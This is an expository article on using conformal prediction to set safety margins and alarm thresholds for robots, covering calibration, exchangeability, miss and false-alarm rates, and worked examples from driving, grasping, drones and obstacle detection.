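# Conformal prediction for monitoring uncertainty and safety in robot control

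## How conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a safety margin

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding the error of a predictive model. It uses the model's errors on recorded cases to calculate a bound that the next error will stay under with a probability the user chooses, such as 95 percent. The method works with any model, including a large neural network too complex to analyse directly, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Roboticists use it to decide how much room a robot should leave around a person or an obstacle, and to set the threshold at which a robot raises an alarm or hands control to a backup.

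Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the method's earliest form to a 1998 paper by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the version that roboticists mostly use, and in 2005 Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer published the first book on the subject, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Some of the ideas go back at least to the 1940s, when statisticians were working on tolerance regions, which are ranges that contain a stated share of a population.

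### A predictor that is usually right

A warehouse robot might use a neural network to predict where a nearby worker will be in one second. The prediction is usually within a few tens of centimetres, but it occasionally misses by more than a metre when the worker turns on the spot to fetch something. The average error is small, but the controller can't rely on it because it has to avoid the worker in every encounter. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) describes the same pattern in learned robot models generally, which perform well on average but fail catastrophically in rare cases.

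Many networks output a confidence with each prediction. A classifier, for instance, ends in a softmax layer, which turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one and look like probabilities. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out that these numbers aren't guaranteed to be reliable, since the network may have overfitted its training data. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) raise the same problem for robots that follow written directions through a building. Engineers often treat a low top softmax value as a sign of doubt, but networks can be overconfident, and their uncertainty estimates often get worse in surroundings unlike the training data. A rule such as "stop when confidence drops below 0.9" therefore has no known error rate.

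Conformal prediction leaves the confidence value unchanged and adjusts the cutoff, based on how that value behaves on fresh cases where the right answer is known. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, an image classifier has labelled about 500 new images. For each image they compute a score, one minus the softmax value of the true label, which is large when the classifier was badly wrong. They find the level that about 90 percent of these scores stay below. From then on, the classifier returns every label whose score is below that level, not only the top-ranked one. The resulting set has several labels for an ambiguous image and one for a clear image, and it contains the true label at least 90 percent of the time.

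### From K errors to one margin

The procedure, known as split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Train the predictor and freeze it.
2. Collect K further cases that played no part in the training. These form the calibration set. For each one compute a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly the outcome fits the prediction. For the warehouse robot the score is the distance in metres between the predicted and the true position.
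3. Choose a target error rate α, the share of errors that is acceptable. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(K+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call its value q.
4. For a new case, the prediction region consists of every outcome whose score would be at most q. With a distance as the score, that is a disc of radius q around the predicted position.

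The probability that the true outcome falls inside the region is the coverage, and the procedure guarantees that it is at least 1−α.

The calibration cases must be separate from the training data because a model usually fits its training data better than new data. Errors on the training data would be too small, and so would the margin. Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data by retraining the model for every candidate outcome. This makes better use of a small dataset, but retraining a neural network for every position a worker might occupy is infeasible on a robot.

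Suppose the warehouse team has recorded K = 99 separate encounters and accepts α = 0.05. The rank is ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the errors range from 0.02 m to 1.10 m and the 95th smallest is 0.43 m, the worker will be within 0.43 m of the predicted position with a probability of at least 95 percent. If the safety rule requires 0.5 m between robot and worker, the planner keeps the robot 0.93 m from the predicted position. The robot is then at least 0.5 m from the worker whenever the prediction error is at most 0.43 m.

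Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, apply this reasoning to a small simulation. Their robot has to pass within 0.6 units of one target at time step 5 and of another at step 15, with a probability of at least 95 percent, and it locates the targets only through noisy sensors. They use the larger of the two sensor errors as the score, so that one bound, q, covers both targets. The planner then aims to pass within 0.6 − q of each sensed position. They repeated the calibration 500 times for each of three calibration set sizes, K. The bound held in 96.3 percent of the trials with K = 100, 94.7 percent with K = 500 and 95.7 percent with K = 1,000, all within the variation expected from 500 trials. The robot completed its task more often, in about 97 percent of cases or more, because a plan that allows for the worst direction of error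 is usually more cautious than it needs to be.

The coverage guarantee holds for any choice of score, but the choice greatly affects how useful the guarantee is. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random noise would give valid coverage as a score, though the regions would be too large or too arbitrary to help anyone. With plain distance as the score, the margin is 0.43 m whether a worker is standing at a bench or running. Dividing each error by an estimate of how variable the errors are in that situation produces a margin that grows with the difficulty of the case.

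### Why the rank rule works

The proof assumes that the new case is of the same kind as the K recorded ones, meaning that all orderings of the K+1 errors, including the new one, are equally likely. It needs no other assumptions about the robot, the network or the worker. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank, from smallest to largest, so the chance that it is among the k smallest is k/(K+1), or slightly more if some errors are equal.

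One gap remains. The robot has to fix its margin before the new error is known, so it can use only the K recorded values. This costs nothing. If the new error is among the k smallest of all K+1, then at most k−1 recorded errors lie below it, and the k-th smallest recorded error is at least as large. If instead the new error exceeds the k-th smallest recorded error, k recorded errors already lie below it and it cannot be among the k smallest. So the new error stays within the margin exactly when it is among the k smallest of the whole collection. With k = ⌈(K+1)(1−α)⌉ this gives

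P(new error ≤ q) ≥ k/(K+1) ≥ 1−α.

Rounding up adds less than one to the rank, so coverage also has an upper limit. When no two errors are equal, the coverage is exactly k/(K+1), which is at most 1−α + 1/(K+1). For the warehouse robot it is exactly 95/100, and with 99 cases it could not have been more than one percentage point above the target. Ties can push coverage higher, and a sensor that rounds every distance to the nearest ten centimetres would produce many of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues add that the limit applies to coverage and not to the size of the region, so a poor predictor still gets a wide margin, though no wider than its errors require.

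The K+1 in the rank rule keeps coverage from falling below 95 percent. With K = 100, the obvious choice would be the 95th smallest error, but its coverage is 95/101, or 94.1 percent. The rule picks the 96th, which gives just over 95 percent.

### How many recorded cases it takes

The rank cannot be larger than the number of recorded errors, K, so K must be at least (1−α)/α. At α = 0.05 the minimum is 19 cases, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest recorded error. With 18 cases the required rank is still 19, so only an infinite margin provides the guarantee, and the robot could never move near a person. The minimum rises to 99 cases at α = 0.01 and to 999 at α = 0.001. When each case requires an hour of driving or a physical trial with a person, this minimum often determines which error rate a team can use.

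The minimum amount of calibration data may still be too little. The 95 percent is marginal coverage, an average over both the possible calibration sets and the possible new cases. A team normally calibrates once and then uses the resulting margin for months. The coverage of that particular margin is fixed but unknown to the team, and it may be above or below 95 percent.

Coverage varies from one calibration set to another, and its exact distribution is known when the cases are independent draws from one distribution and no errors are equal. If each error is replaced by its percentile in the true distribution of errors, the percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage of a margin set at the k-th smallest error equals that error's percentile. The k-th smallest of K independent uniform numbers follows a Beta distribution, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters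 k and K+1−k. For the warehouse robot this is Beta(95, 5), with a mean of 95 percent and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44 percent of calibration sets give a margin with less than 95 percent coverage, and about one in forty gives less than 90 percent.

| Calibration cases (α = 0.05) | Error used as the margin | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 90% |
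|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | none: the margin is infinite | – | – |
| 19 | largest | 4.8 points | 13.5% |
| 99 | 95th smallest | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 950th smallest | 0.7 points | less than one in a million |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases as a rule of thumb, which at α = 0.1 typically keeps coverage between 88 and 92 percent. That range assumes an unlimited number of new cases. Coverage varies more over a limited batch, and Marques F. (2023) derives its exact distribution in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. This distribution depends only on α, K and the batch size.

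A team that cannot collect more data can use a larger margin to protect against an unlucky calibration set. The team can calculate how much larger it should be from the Beta distribution. If the warehouse robot uses the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th, its coverage is at least 95 percent for 96 out of every 100 calibration sets. If the 98th error is 0.71 m, the margin around every worker grows by 28 cm. This kind of guarantee, called calibration-conditional coverage, involves one probability for the draw of the calibration set and another for the new case. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does the reverse calculation, starting with the desired confidence and finding the number of cases needed.

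Formulas based on general inequalities are simpler than the exact distribution but can need far more calibration data. Lindemann and colleagues give one that raises the level 1−α by √(ln(1/β)/2K), where β is the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. With K = 99 and α = β = 0.05, it adds 0.12, which pushes the level above 100 percent and makes the margin infinite. At these values of α and β, the formula needs more than 600 cases to give a finite margin, whereas the exact distribution gave one with 99. Lindemann and colleagues also list tighter variants, which matter for small robot datasets. Both kinds of coverage are still averages over situations, so the margin may fail more often in a dark aisle than in a bright one.

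### Exchangeability, and how robots break it

Everything above depends on the errors being exchangeable, which means that every reordering of them has the same joint probability distribution. Suppose 100 errors are printed on cards, 99 from the calibration set and one from today. If the errors are exchangeable, even an expert could do no better than chance at picking out today's card from its place in the order. Cases drawn independently from one unchanging source are exchangeable. So are cases picked at random, without replacement, from a single finite log, even though each pick affects the next. The Beta distribution in the previous paragraphs needs the stronger condition of independent draws.

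Exchangeability is a weak assumption by the standards of statistics, but robot data often violate it, most commonly because of how the data are recorded. A camera running at ten frames per second produces 600 predictions a minute, but if the predictor is wrong about a worker in one frame, it will very probably be wrong in the next. Those 600 errors may therefore carry no more information as calibration cases than a handful of separate encounters. A guarantee for one prediction also does not extend to a run of predictions. Even if successive errors were independent, 20 prediction regions with 95 percent coverage each would all contain the true outcome only 36 percent of the time.

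Feliren and colleagues measured this effect on navigation robots in simulated buildings. When they pooled individual steps from many runs into one calibration set, coverage fell short of the target in most of their settings. They then gave each complete run a single score, the worst score of any step in it. Whole runs can be exchangeable even when the steps within them are not, and a bound on the worst step holds for every step in the run. When they drew calibration and test runs at random from the same pool 300 times, the average coverage of complete runs was within 0.2 percentage points of the target in every condition they reported. This method leaves fewer calibration cases, since a thousand steps from 20 runs count as 20 cases.

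Distribution shift, a change in conditions between calibration and use, is harder to correct. In the same experiments, when the method was calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in new ones, coverage of complete runs fell below the target, although the average share of covered steps still met it. Lindemann and colleagues list calibration in a simulator as a typical cause, along with new traffic situations and weather. If the team can put a limit on how much the new conditions differ, it can widen the margin to match, though a high limit may make the margin infinite. Adaptive methods, which adjust the threshold as errors come in, don't need such a limit, but they replace the guarantee on each single case with one on the long-run average.

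The third violation arises only with machines that act. When the warehouse team installs its 0.93 m clearance, the robot starts to take wider paths than it took during the 99 recorded encounters. Workers may respond by, perhaps, walking more boldly, and the recorded errors then no longer describe their behaviour. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. In their example, a car plans its route around a pedestrian with a safety radius. The radius affects the car's plan, the plan affects what the pedestrian does, and the pedestrian's behaviour determines what the radius should have been, so recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car are of little use once the car accelerates.

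The proposed solution is to change the plan in small steps. The car starts with a radius large enough to be safe under its initial plan, 2 m in the example, and drives that plan repeatedly while it collects new pedestrian paths. The planner recalibrates on these paths, then adds an allowance for how much the next plan could alter the pedestrian's movement. The allowance depends on the assumption that a small change in the car's driving can produce only a proportionately small change in the pedestrian's path. Under this assumption, the guarantee carries over from one plan to the next. This is a strong assumption for real pedestrians, because a slight increase in the car's speed can make someone wait instead of crossing.

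### The monitoring loop

So far the margin has gone into a plan before the robot moves, but the same arithmetic can also run as a check while the robot is moving. A runtime monitor is a program that, many times a second, reads the sensors, computes a safety score, compares it with a threshold, and triggers a response if the score is on the wrong side. The safety score measures how far the robot is from a violation, for example by its distance to the nearest person. Usually the distance that matters is a second or more in the future, in which case the monitor uses a surrogate safety score, an estimate computed from what is known now.

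Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold, and the calibration cases determine which kind of error it limits. Suppose a low score means danger and the monitor raises an alarm at or below the threshold. If the calibration set contains only recorded dangerous cases, the rank rule sets the threshold so that at least 1−α of new dangerous cases will fall at or below it. This limits the miss rate, the share of dangerous cases without an alarm. The false alarm rate then depends on how well the score separates safe cases from dangerous ones. Calibrating only on safe cases, with the ranking reversed, limits false alarms but not misses. Limiting the miss rate to 5 percent therefore requires at least 19 recorded dangerous cases, and few teams have that many.

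The response can take several forms. Feliren and colleagues' navigation robots ask for help when the set of plausible next moves exceeds a chosen size. Other systems have a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks unsafe, or a backup controller, which takes over and stops the robot. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies the idea to aircraft, adding conformal prediction to a prediction model and a classifier that judges a situation by the most similar recorded ones.

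The controller in *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (Vahs, Choi and colleagues, 2026) repeats the whole calculation during flight. It has to fly a small quadrotor, carrying a load on a string of unknown length, around a square without hitting anything. The controller keeps a set of guesses about the string. For each candidate trajectory, it draws K guesses, simulates the flight under each, and records how close the drone comes to an obstacle. Each simulated flight's score is the negative of that distance, so a score above zero means a collision. The scores are sorted from lowest to highest, and if the one at rank ⌈(K+1)(1−α)⌉ is zero or less, the trajectory counts as safe with a probability of at least 1−α. The controller also always optimises a more cautious trajectory as a backup. Because the scores come from simulations and not from recorded errors,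 the guarantee depends on the quality of the guesses. Vahs and colleagues acknowledge that it can occasionally fail when the guesses represent the true uncertainty badly.

Comparing a score with the threshold takes almost no time, because the threshold is computed in advance. The few thousand scores behind it can be sorted the day before, and the system in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* runs on a palm-sized computer that draws under 30 watts. The time needed to respond is a tighter constraint. Suppose the warehouse robot travels at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s², so it stops in one second over 0.75 m. If the monitor runs ten times a second and takes another tenth of a second to process each image, up to 0.2 seconds pass before the brakes engage. The robot may therefore stop as much as 1.2 seconds after the danger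 first shows in the data. If the monitor predicted only one second ahead, the robot could still be moving at 0.3 m/s when the worker arrives. The score must therefore be based on predictions at least 1.2 seconds ahead, and the calibration errors must come from predictions over that same interval. Those errors will be larger than the ones used to set the 0.43 m margin.

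## A warning system calibrated on about fifty dangerous situations

For a miss rate of 5 percent, the rank rule needs at least 19 recorded dangerous cases. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that a driver warning system can meet such a target with 50 to 70 dangerous cases and still raise few false alarms. The method turns the output of whatever prediction model the robot already has into one score, and calibrates the alarm on dangerous examples alone. The paper was first posted in 2021 and appears to be the earliest statement of the idea in the form that later robot monitors use.

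Parts of the idea are older. Vovk and colleagues described calibration by category in 2003, calling it Mondrian conformal prediction. In *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020) built a conformal monitor for a network that reads traffic signs. It raises an alarm when an image could plausibly match more than one type of sign. The guarantee limits the classifier's errors across all inputs, with no separate limit for dangerous ones.

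That difference matters when danger is rare. If 50 of 1,000 recorded situations are dangerous, a system that misses all 50 and gets everything else right has an error rate of only 5 percent. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) gives a small mathematical example in which the predictor with the lowest total error never predicts a failure once at least 87.5 percent of the cases are successes. More data doesn't help, because never raising an alarm minimises total error in this example.

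### The true safety score and its surrogate

Luo and colleagues write Z for what will happen in the next few seconds if nobody gives a warning, and Y for the model's prediction of it. The true safety score, f(Z), is higher when the real outcome is safer. For a car, it might be the distance to the nearest other car. The user chooses a threshold f₀, and a situation counts as unsafe if f(Z) is below f₀.

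The surrogate safety score, g(Y), uses the prediction instead. If the model predicts the paths of other cars, g can be the same formula as f, applied to predicted positions instead of real ones. If the model predicts only the chance that a stack of boxes will stay upright, that chance can serve as g. The requirement is then

P(alarm | f(Z) < f₀) ≥ 1−α,

which says that the miss rate must be at most α. An alarm that never stops ringing would satisfy it, so Luo and colleagues also want a low false alarm rate, P(alarm | f(Z) ≥ f₀). They give this second aim lower priority, on the grounds that an unnecessary warning may be only an inconvenience while a missed danger can be a catastrophe.

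The alarm threshold on g differs from f₀. Suppose f₀ is 5 metres and the model often predicts gaps that are 2 metres too wide. Calibration will then set the alarm at a predicted gap of about 7 metres, without anyone having to identify this error first.

The definition of Z also requires recordings that show what happens without a warning. Once drivers start braking at the alarm, new recordings no longer show whether the danger was real. Farid and colleagues had this problem when testing a small drone that stopped whenever their failure predictor raised an alarm. They repeated each stopped flight with the predictor switched off to see whether the drone would have crashed. Repeating dangerous situations this way would be unacceptable in a car with people in it.

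### Ranking a new situation among the dangerous ones

Suppose a team has recorded K situations, M of which turned out to be unsafe. The algorithm ignores the safe ones and computes g for each unsafe one. For a new prediction, it computes g and ranks the result among all M+1 scores, from most dangerous-looking (rank 1) to safest-looking (rank M+1), breaking ties at random. The system raises the alarm if the rank divided by M+1 is at most 1−α, so it stays silent only when the new situation looks safer than nearly all the recorded dangerous ones.

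The limit on misses follows from the same argument as the rank rule. If the new situation is dangerous and exchangeable with the M recorded dangerous ones, each of the M+1 ranks is equally likely. The system misses it only at a rank above (1−α)(M+1). At most α(M+1)+1 ranks lie that high, and each has a probability of 1/(M+1), so

P(miss) ≤ α + 1/(M+1).

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its thresholds using only successful runs, which limits false alarms instead.

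The published bound is slightly loose. With M = 39 and α = 0.05, there are 40 ranks, and the alarm sounds for ranks 1 to 38. It does not sound for the two safest-looking ranks, 39 and 40, so the system misses exactly 2/40, or 5 percent, of dangerous situations. The published bound is 0.05 + 1/40, or 7.5 percent.

The looseness has a small practical drawback. To guarantee 5 percent, Luo and colleagues subtract 1/(M+1) from the target before they run the algorithm. With 39 examples they would run it at 2.5 percent, and the system would be silent on only one rank. It would miss half as many dangers as the team had agreed to accept, but it would raise more false alarms. This happens only when α(M+1) is a whole number. With a fortieth example, the same method leaves two silent ranks out of 41, a miss rate of 4.9 percent. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy,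 2026) avoids the problem by setting the number of silent ranks to exactly ⌊α(M+1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

With too few examples of dangerous situations, a warning system raises many false alarms however good its score is. Luo and colleagues prove that a rule which uses only the order of the scores must raise false alarms in at least 1−(M+1)α of safe situations, where M is the number of dangerous examples and α is the target rate of missed dangers. For nine examples and a 5 percent target, that is half of them. A new dangerous situation is equally likely to take any of the ten possible ranks among the examples, so always staying silent on the safest-looking rank would miss 10 percent of dangerous situations, twice the target. The system can therefore stay silent on that rank only half of the time, chosen at random, and even a score that separated safe from dangerous perfectly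 would leave it with false alarms in half of all safe situations. At 19 examples, this lower limit reaches zero.

### The driving tests

Luo and colleagues tested the algorithm on recorded city traffic. They predicted the paths of other road users with Trajectron++, an existing neural network, and used a weighted distance between the car and another vehicle as the safety score. The weighting depends on the car's speed and direction, so a vehicle straight ahead counts as closer than one the same distance away to the side. They calculated the score for both the real and the predicted positions.

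The recordings came from two public datasets, nuScenes, with 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and a Lyft dataset, with about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each. Paths within one scene are correlated, so Luo and colleagues drew a single path at random from each scene. They randomly split the data into calibration and test sets 100 times and averaged the results. The calibration sets had 50 to 70 unsafe examples for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft.

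The average miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting tested, and even these few examples were enough to guarantee a rate within one or two percentage points of the target. On nuScenes the false alarm rate was well below 1 percent. These are strong results for an off-the-shelf predictor, but the test defined "unsafe" broadly. The nuScenes calibration split has 105 scenes. With one path from each, 50 to 70 unsafe examples would mean that roughly half to two-thirds of situations fell below f₀. The system was therefore recognising close traffic. Near-collisions are much rarer and probably harder to predict.

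In another test, Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples from the calibration set to increase the share of unsafe ones. The results barely changed, as expected, since the algorithm ignores safe examples. A team can therefore collect data where danger is common, such as at a bad junction, as long as the dangerous situations there resemble those that drivers will meet elsewhere.

The driver's experience of the system depends on how common danger is. If one situation in a thousand is dangerous, a system with a 5 percent miss rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate produces more than ten false alarms for every correct one. Drivers may well learn to ignore the alarm, and the guaranteed miss rate doesn't count dangerous situations in which the alarm sounded but the driver ignored it.

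### A grasping robot and a random score

Luo and colleagues also tested a robot arm that picks up objects, using simulated grasps from the Dex-Net 4.0 dataset. A neural network estimates the probability that a grasp will succeed from the object's shape and the proposed grasp. They used this probability as the surrogate score and counted a failed pick as unsafe. With a target miss rate of 5 percent, the system missed 5 percent of failures and raised false alarms for 11 percent of successful picks. With a target of 10 percent, it missed 10 percent of failures and the false alarm rate fell to 4 percent.

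This trade-off comes from the overlap between the scores of safe and dangerous situations. If every failed grasp scored below every successful one, a threshold between the two groups would make no errors. In practice, the network gives some failures high scores, and an alarm that catches them must also sound for successful grasps that score the same or lower. More calibration data makes the threshold more accurate, but only a better score can reduce the overlap.

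Luo and colleagues made the score worse on purpose to show how much the false alarm rate depends on it. They mixed random numbers into the network's probability, first at a quarter of the weight and then at half, and the false alarm rate rose each time. When they used random numbers alone, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false alarm rate was 90 to 95 percent. A random score has the same distribution in safe and dangerous situations, so an alarm that sounds in 95 percent of dangerous situations also sounds in 95 percent of safe ones.

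The miss bound holds for any score, so meeting the miss target is not evidence that the model works. A team has to measure the false alarm rate on safe situations to find out whether the system can distinguish them from dangerous ones.

A recent driving monitor performed almost like a random alarm. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision-language models, which are neural networks that answer questions about pictures, on simulated drives. The team gave each model camera images with a planned path drawn on them and asked whether the path was safe. Without calibration, the models flagged only 4.6 and 39.1 percent of the paths that led to a collision. They then calibrated the alarm with a separate threshold for unsafe cases, aiming to miss no more than 10 percent of them. With the models'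 own answer probabilities as the score, the alarm caught over 99 percent of collisions but also sounded for at least 95.6 percent of safe paths.

The models' internal activations held useful information that their answers lacked. Marques and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these activations and used its output as the score. The alarm then caught 89.6 percent of collisions with one model and 88.4 percent with the other, at false alarm rates of 51.8 and 44.5 percent. False alarms on about half of safe paths are still too many for a car. Consecutive video frames violate exchangeability, so the 10 percent target was not strictly guaranteed in this test. When the team replaced the separate thresholds for safe and unsafe cases with a single one, the share of collisions caught fell to 70.9 and 66.7 percent.

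A forecast can also improve a score. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* compares two scores for a monitor that must alert the pilot a quarter of a second before the aircraft's sideways acceleration reaches half a g. One score is the current acceleration, and the other is the acceleration predicted for a quarter of a second later. The monitor was calibrated on 50 simulated flights in which the acceleration reached half a g. Both scores kept the miss rate close to or below the target, but the predicted acceleration caused false alarms on fewer safe flights.

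Even with a good score, a stricter target can cause many more false alarms. Sandireddy tested two small fire and smoke detectors on 4,306 images, using half for calibration and half for testing in each of 200 random splits. At a conventional fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3 percent of fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4 percent. When calibrated to a target miss rate of 5 percent, both detectors met the target on average, with false alarm rates between 1.2 and 3.0 percent, depending on the detector and on how the software combined several detections in one image. At a 1 percent target, the false alarm rates were between 6.7 and 21.9 percent.

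The hardest examples cause this increase. At a 1 percent target, the threshold depends only on the dangerous cases that looked the very safest to the model. In Sandireddy's data, these included distant fires a few pixels wide and a cooling-tower plume that someone had labelled as smoke. The detector gave some of these images a score of zero, so no threshold above zero could catch them. A few doubtful labels can therefore strongly affect how often a strict alarm goes off, and a team with 50 dangerous examples should probably check the hardest few one by one.

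### How many examples a stronger guarantee needs

Luo and colleagues present needing only a few examples as their main advance over standard statistical learning. The standard guarantee there is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Like calibration-conditional coverage, it holds with high confidence for the particular threshold a team ends up with, not only on average.

The usual way to get a PAC guarantee is to measure the miss rate on the M dangerous examples and add an allowance from Hoeffding's inequality. The allowance, √(ln(1/β)/2M), has the same form as the one in Lindemann and colleagues' formula for margins, with β again the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. Even if the system misses none of the M examples, the allowance alone has to be at most α, so

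M ≥ ln(1/β)/(2α²).

The required number thus grows with 1/α², whereas the conformal minimum grows with 1/α.

Much of this gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), Tong, Feng and Li derived a PAC guarantee from ranks that needs far fewer examples, though Luo and colleagues later called the Hoeffding allowance the tightest possible up to constants. If a team sets the alarm threshold at the highest score among its M dangerous examples, the true miss rate can exceed α only when all M examples fell within the lower 1−α of the distribution of dangerous scores. For independent examples, the chance of that is at most (1−α)^M. To keep this chance at or below β, the team needs M ≥ ln β / ln(1−α), which means at least 59 examples when α = β = 0.05.

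| Guarantee | 10% miss rate | 5% miss rate | 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, on average over calibration sets | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| PAC with 95% confidence, from ranks | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| PAC with 95% confidence, from Hoeffding's inequality | 150 | 600 | 14,979 |

The stronger PAC guarantee therefore takes about three times as many dangerous examples as the conformal one, and it causes more false alarms. With 59 examples, a warning system can stay silent on the three safest-looking ranks out of 60 and miss 5 percent of dangerous situations on average. If the team wants 95 percent confidence that its own threshold meets that target, the system can stay silent on only the safest-looking rank. The PAC guarantee also requires independent examples, while the conformal one requires only exchangeability.

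Farid and colleagues argue for the stronger guarantee. On a toy problem, they calibrated conformal failure predictors on many datasets, with a target miss rate of 5 percent. The average miss rate met the target, but many individual predictors exceeded it. Their method, based on PAC-Bayes theory, trains a neural network to predict failures by minimising a guaranteed bound on its errors. It can bound misses and false alarms at the same time. For the drone it took 20,000 simulated environments, half to prepare the network and half to compute the guarantee. Nobody could collect that many crash-prone runs on the road. In 30 real flights through obstacles, the predictor missed no crashes and raised three false alarms.

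### One driver and a fleet

The conformal guarantee limits the chance of a miss in each dangerous situation, but misses can still be correlated, so that one makes the next more likely. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to an individual driver, because collisions are rare and most drivers will not face more than one. A company with thousands of cars faces many dangerous situations every year, so it also has to consider whether misses will cluster.

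Misses can cluster because the situations have something in common. A snowstorm, for example, may make the prediction model less accurate in every car in a city on the same evening. Luo and colleagues consider this unavoidable when data are correlated. But misses would be linked even if the situations were independent, because every car uses a threshold from the same calibration set. If the recorded dangers happened to be easy to detect, the threshold will be too low for the whole fleet.

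The size of this effect follows from the results of Marques F. on shared calibration sets. With 39 dangerous examples and two silent ranks, the chance of missing the first dangerous situation is 2/40, or 5 percent. After one miss, the chance of missing the next rises to 3/41, or 7.3 percent, because the miss is evidence that the threshold is too low. The miss rate over many situations varies between calibration sets, following a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 38. The mean rate is 5 percent, but about 41 percent of calibration sets give a higher rate, and about 9 percent give a rate above 10 percent.

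For a fleet that meets 10,000 dangerous situations a year, the warning system misses an average of 500. There is about a one in eleven chance that it misses more than 1,000 and nearly a one in five chance that it misses fewer than 200, and the operator can't tell in advance which will happen.

Luo and colleagues report evidence that users need not worry much about correlated misses. Over 100 random splits of the Lyft data, the variance of the miss rate was below 0.003 at every target. But the corresponding standard deviations were between 3 and 5 percentage points, and at a target of 2 percent the figure was 3.1 points, more than the target itself. Part of that spread comes from the limited number of dangerous situations in each test set. The test also used only one path per scene, which removed the correlation within scenes that a real fleet would encounter.

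Luo and colleagues suggest insurance for users who can't tolerate many misses at once. A fleet operator can also choose a more cautious rank, as in the PAC guarantee, or collect more dangerous examples. Both steps reduce the risk from an unlucky calibration set, but misses during a snowstorm would still not be independent.

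## Bounding what a robot's vision may have missed

A robot in an unfamiliar room must find the obstacles before it can plan a path around them. If its vision places a chair half a metre from its true position, the robot may hit it even with a good planner. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction to enlarge every obstacle a detector reports by enough to cover the detector's errors.

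Their detector, 3DETR, is an off-the-shelf neural network that takes the 3D points from a depth camera and draws a box around each object it finds. A box may be too small or in the wrong place, so Dixit and colleagues push every face of every box outwards by the same distance, q, without changing the network. The planner then treats the enlarged boxes as solid. A chair that has no box of its own still counts as detected if its neighbours' enlarged boxes cover it.

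### One room is one calibration case

For calibration, Dixit and colleagues simulated 400 rooms, each 8 metres square with one to five randomly placed chairs, and used the same 2,000 viewpoints in every room. A room's nonconformity score is the smallest q at which the enlarged boxes contain every visible object from all 2,000 viewpoints, so a single viewpoint can determine the score. Because each room has only one score, the 800,000 views provide 400 calibration cases.

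Enlarging the boxes changes the robot's path, so it sees the furniture from angles that images from its usual paths didn't include. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tackled a similar problem with pedestrians by changing the plan in small steps. Furniture doesn't react to the robot, which allows the simpler solution of scoring each room by its worst viewpoint. If q is at least as large as the room's score, the boxes are large enough from every viewpoint, whatever route the planner chooses. Errors in predicting moving people need other methods.

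The 2,000 viewpoints are a sample, since nobody could check every position in a room. The planner builds its routes from the same sample, but the camera also takes images between those points. The bound covers those images only if their errors are no worse than the errors at the sampled viewpoints.

Dixit and colleagues set α at 0.15 and wanted 99 percent confidence that their own calibration set would meet this target. This requires using the 357th smallest of the 400 scores, as calculated from the Beta distribution, instead of the 341st given by the plain rank rule. The margin was 0.75 m in the main simulations.

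The 15 percent is a share of rooms. A robot that visits a different home every day would meet a room with a detection error on at most about one day in seven. But a robot that works in a single office samples only one room, and if it makes a detection error there, it may misjudge the same chair every day.

A bound on detection errors gives a bound on collisions only if the planner is suitable. The planner in these tests treats the space behind furniture as unknown, stays within space the robot has found to be free, and avoids any state from which a collision would be inevitable. The argument also assumes that the obstacles stay still and the robot knows its own position.

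### Tests in simulated and real rooms

The main baseline was calibrated on the average error over rooms and viewpoints. Most views are easy, so its margin was only 0.05 m. In 100 new simulated rooms, it labeled part of an obstacle as free space in 54 percent of rooms, and the robot collided in 14 percent. The version calibrated on the worst viewpoint had no such errors and no collisions.

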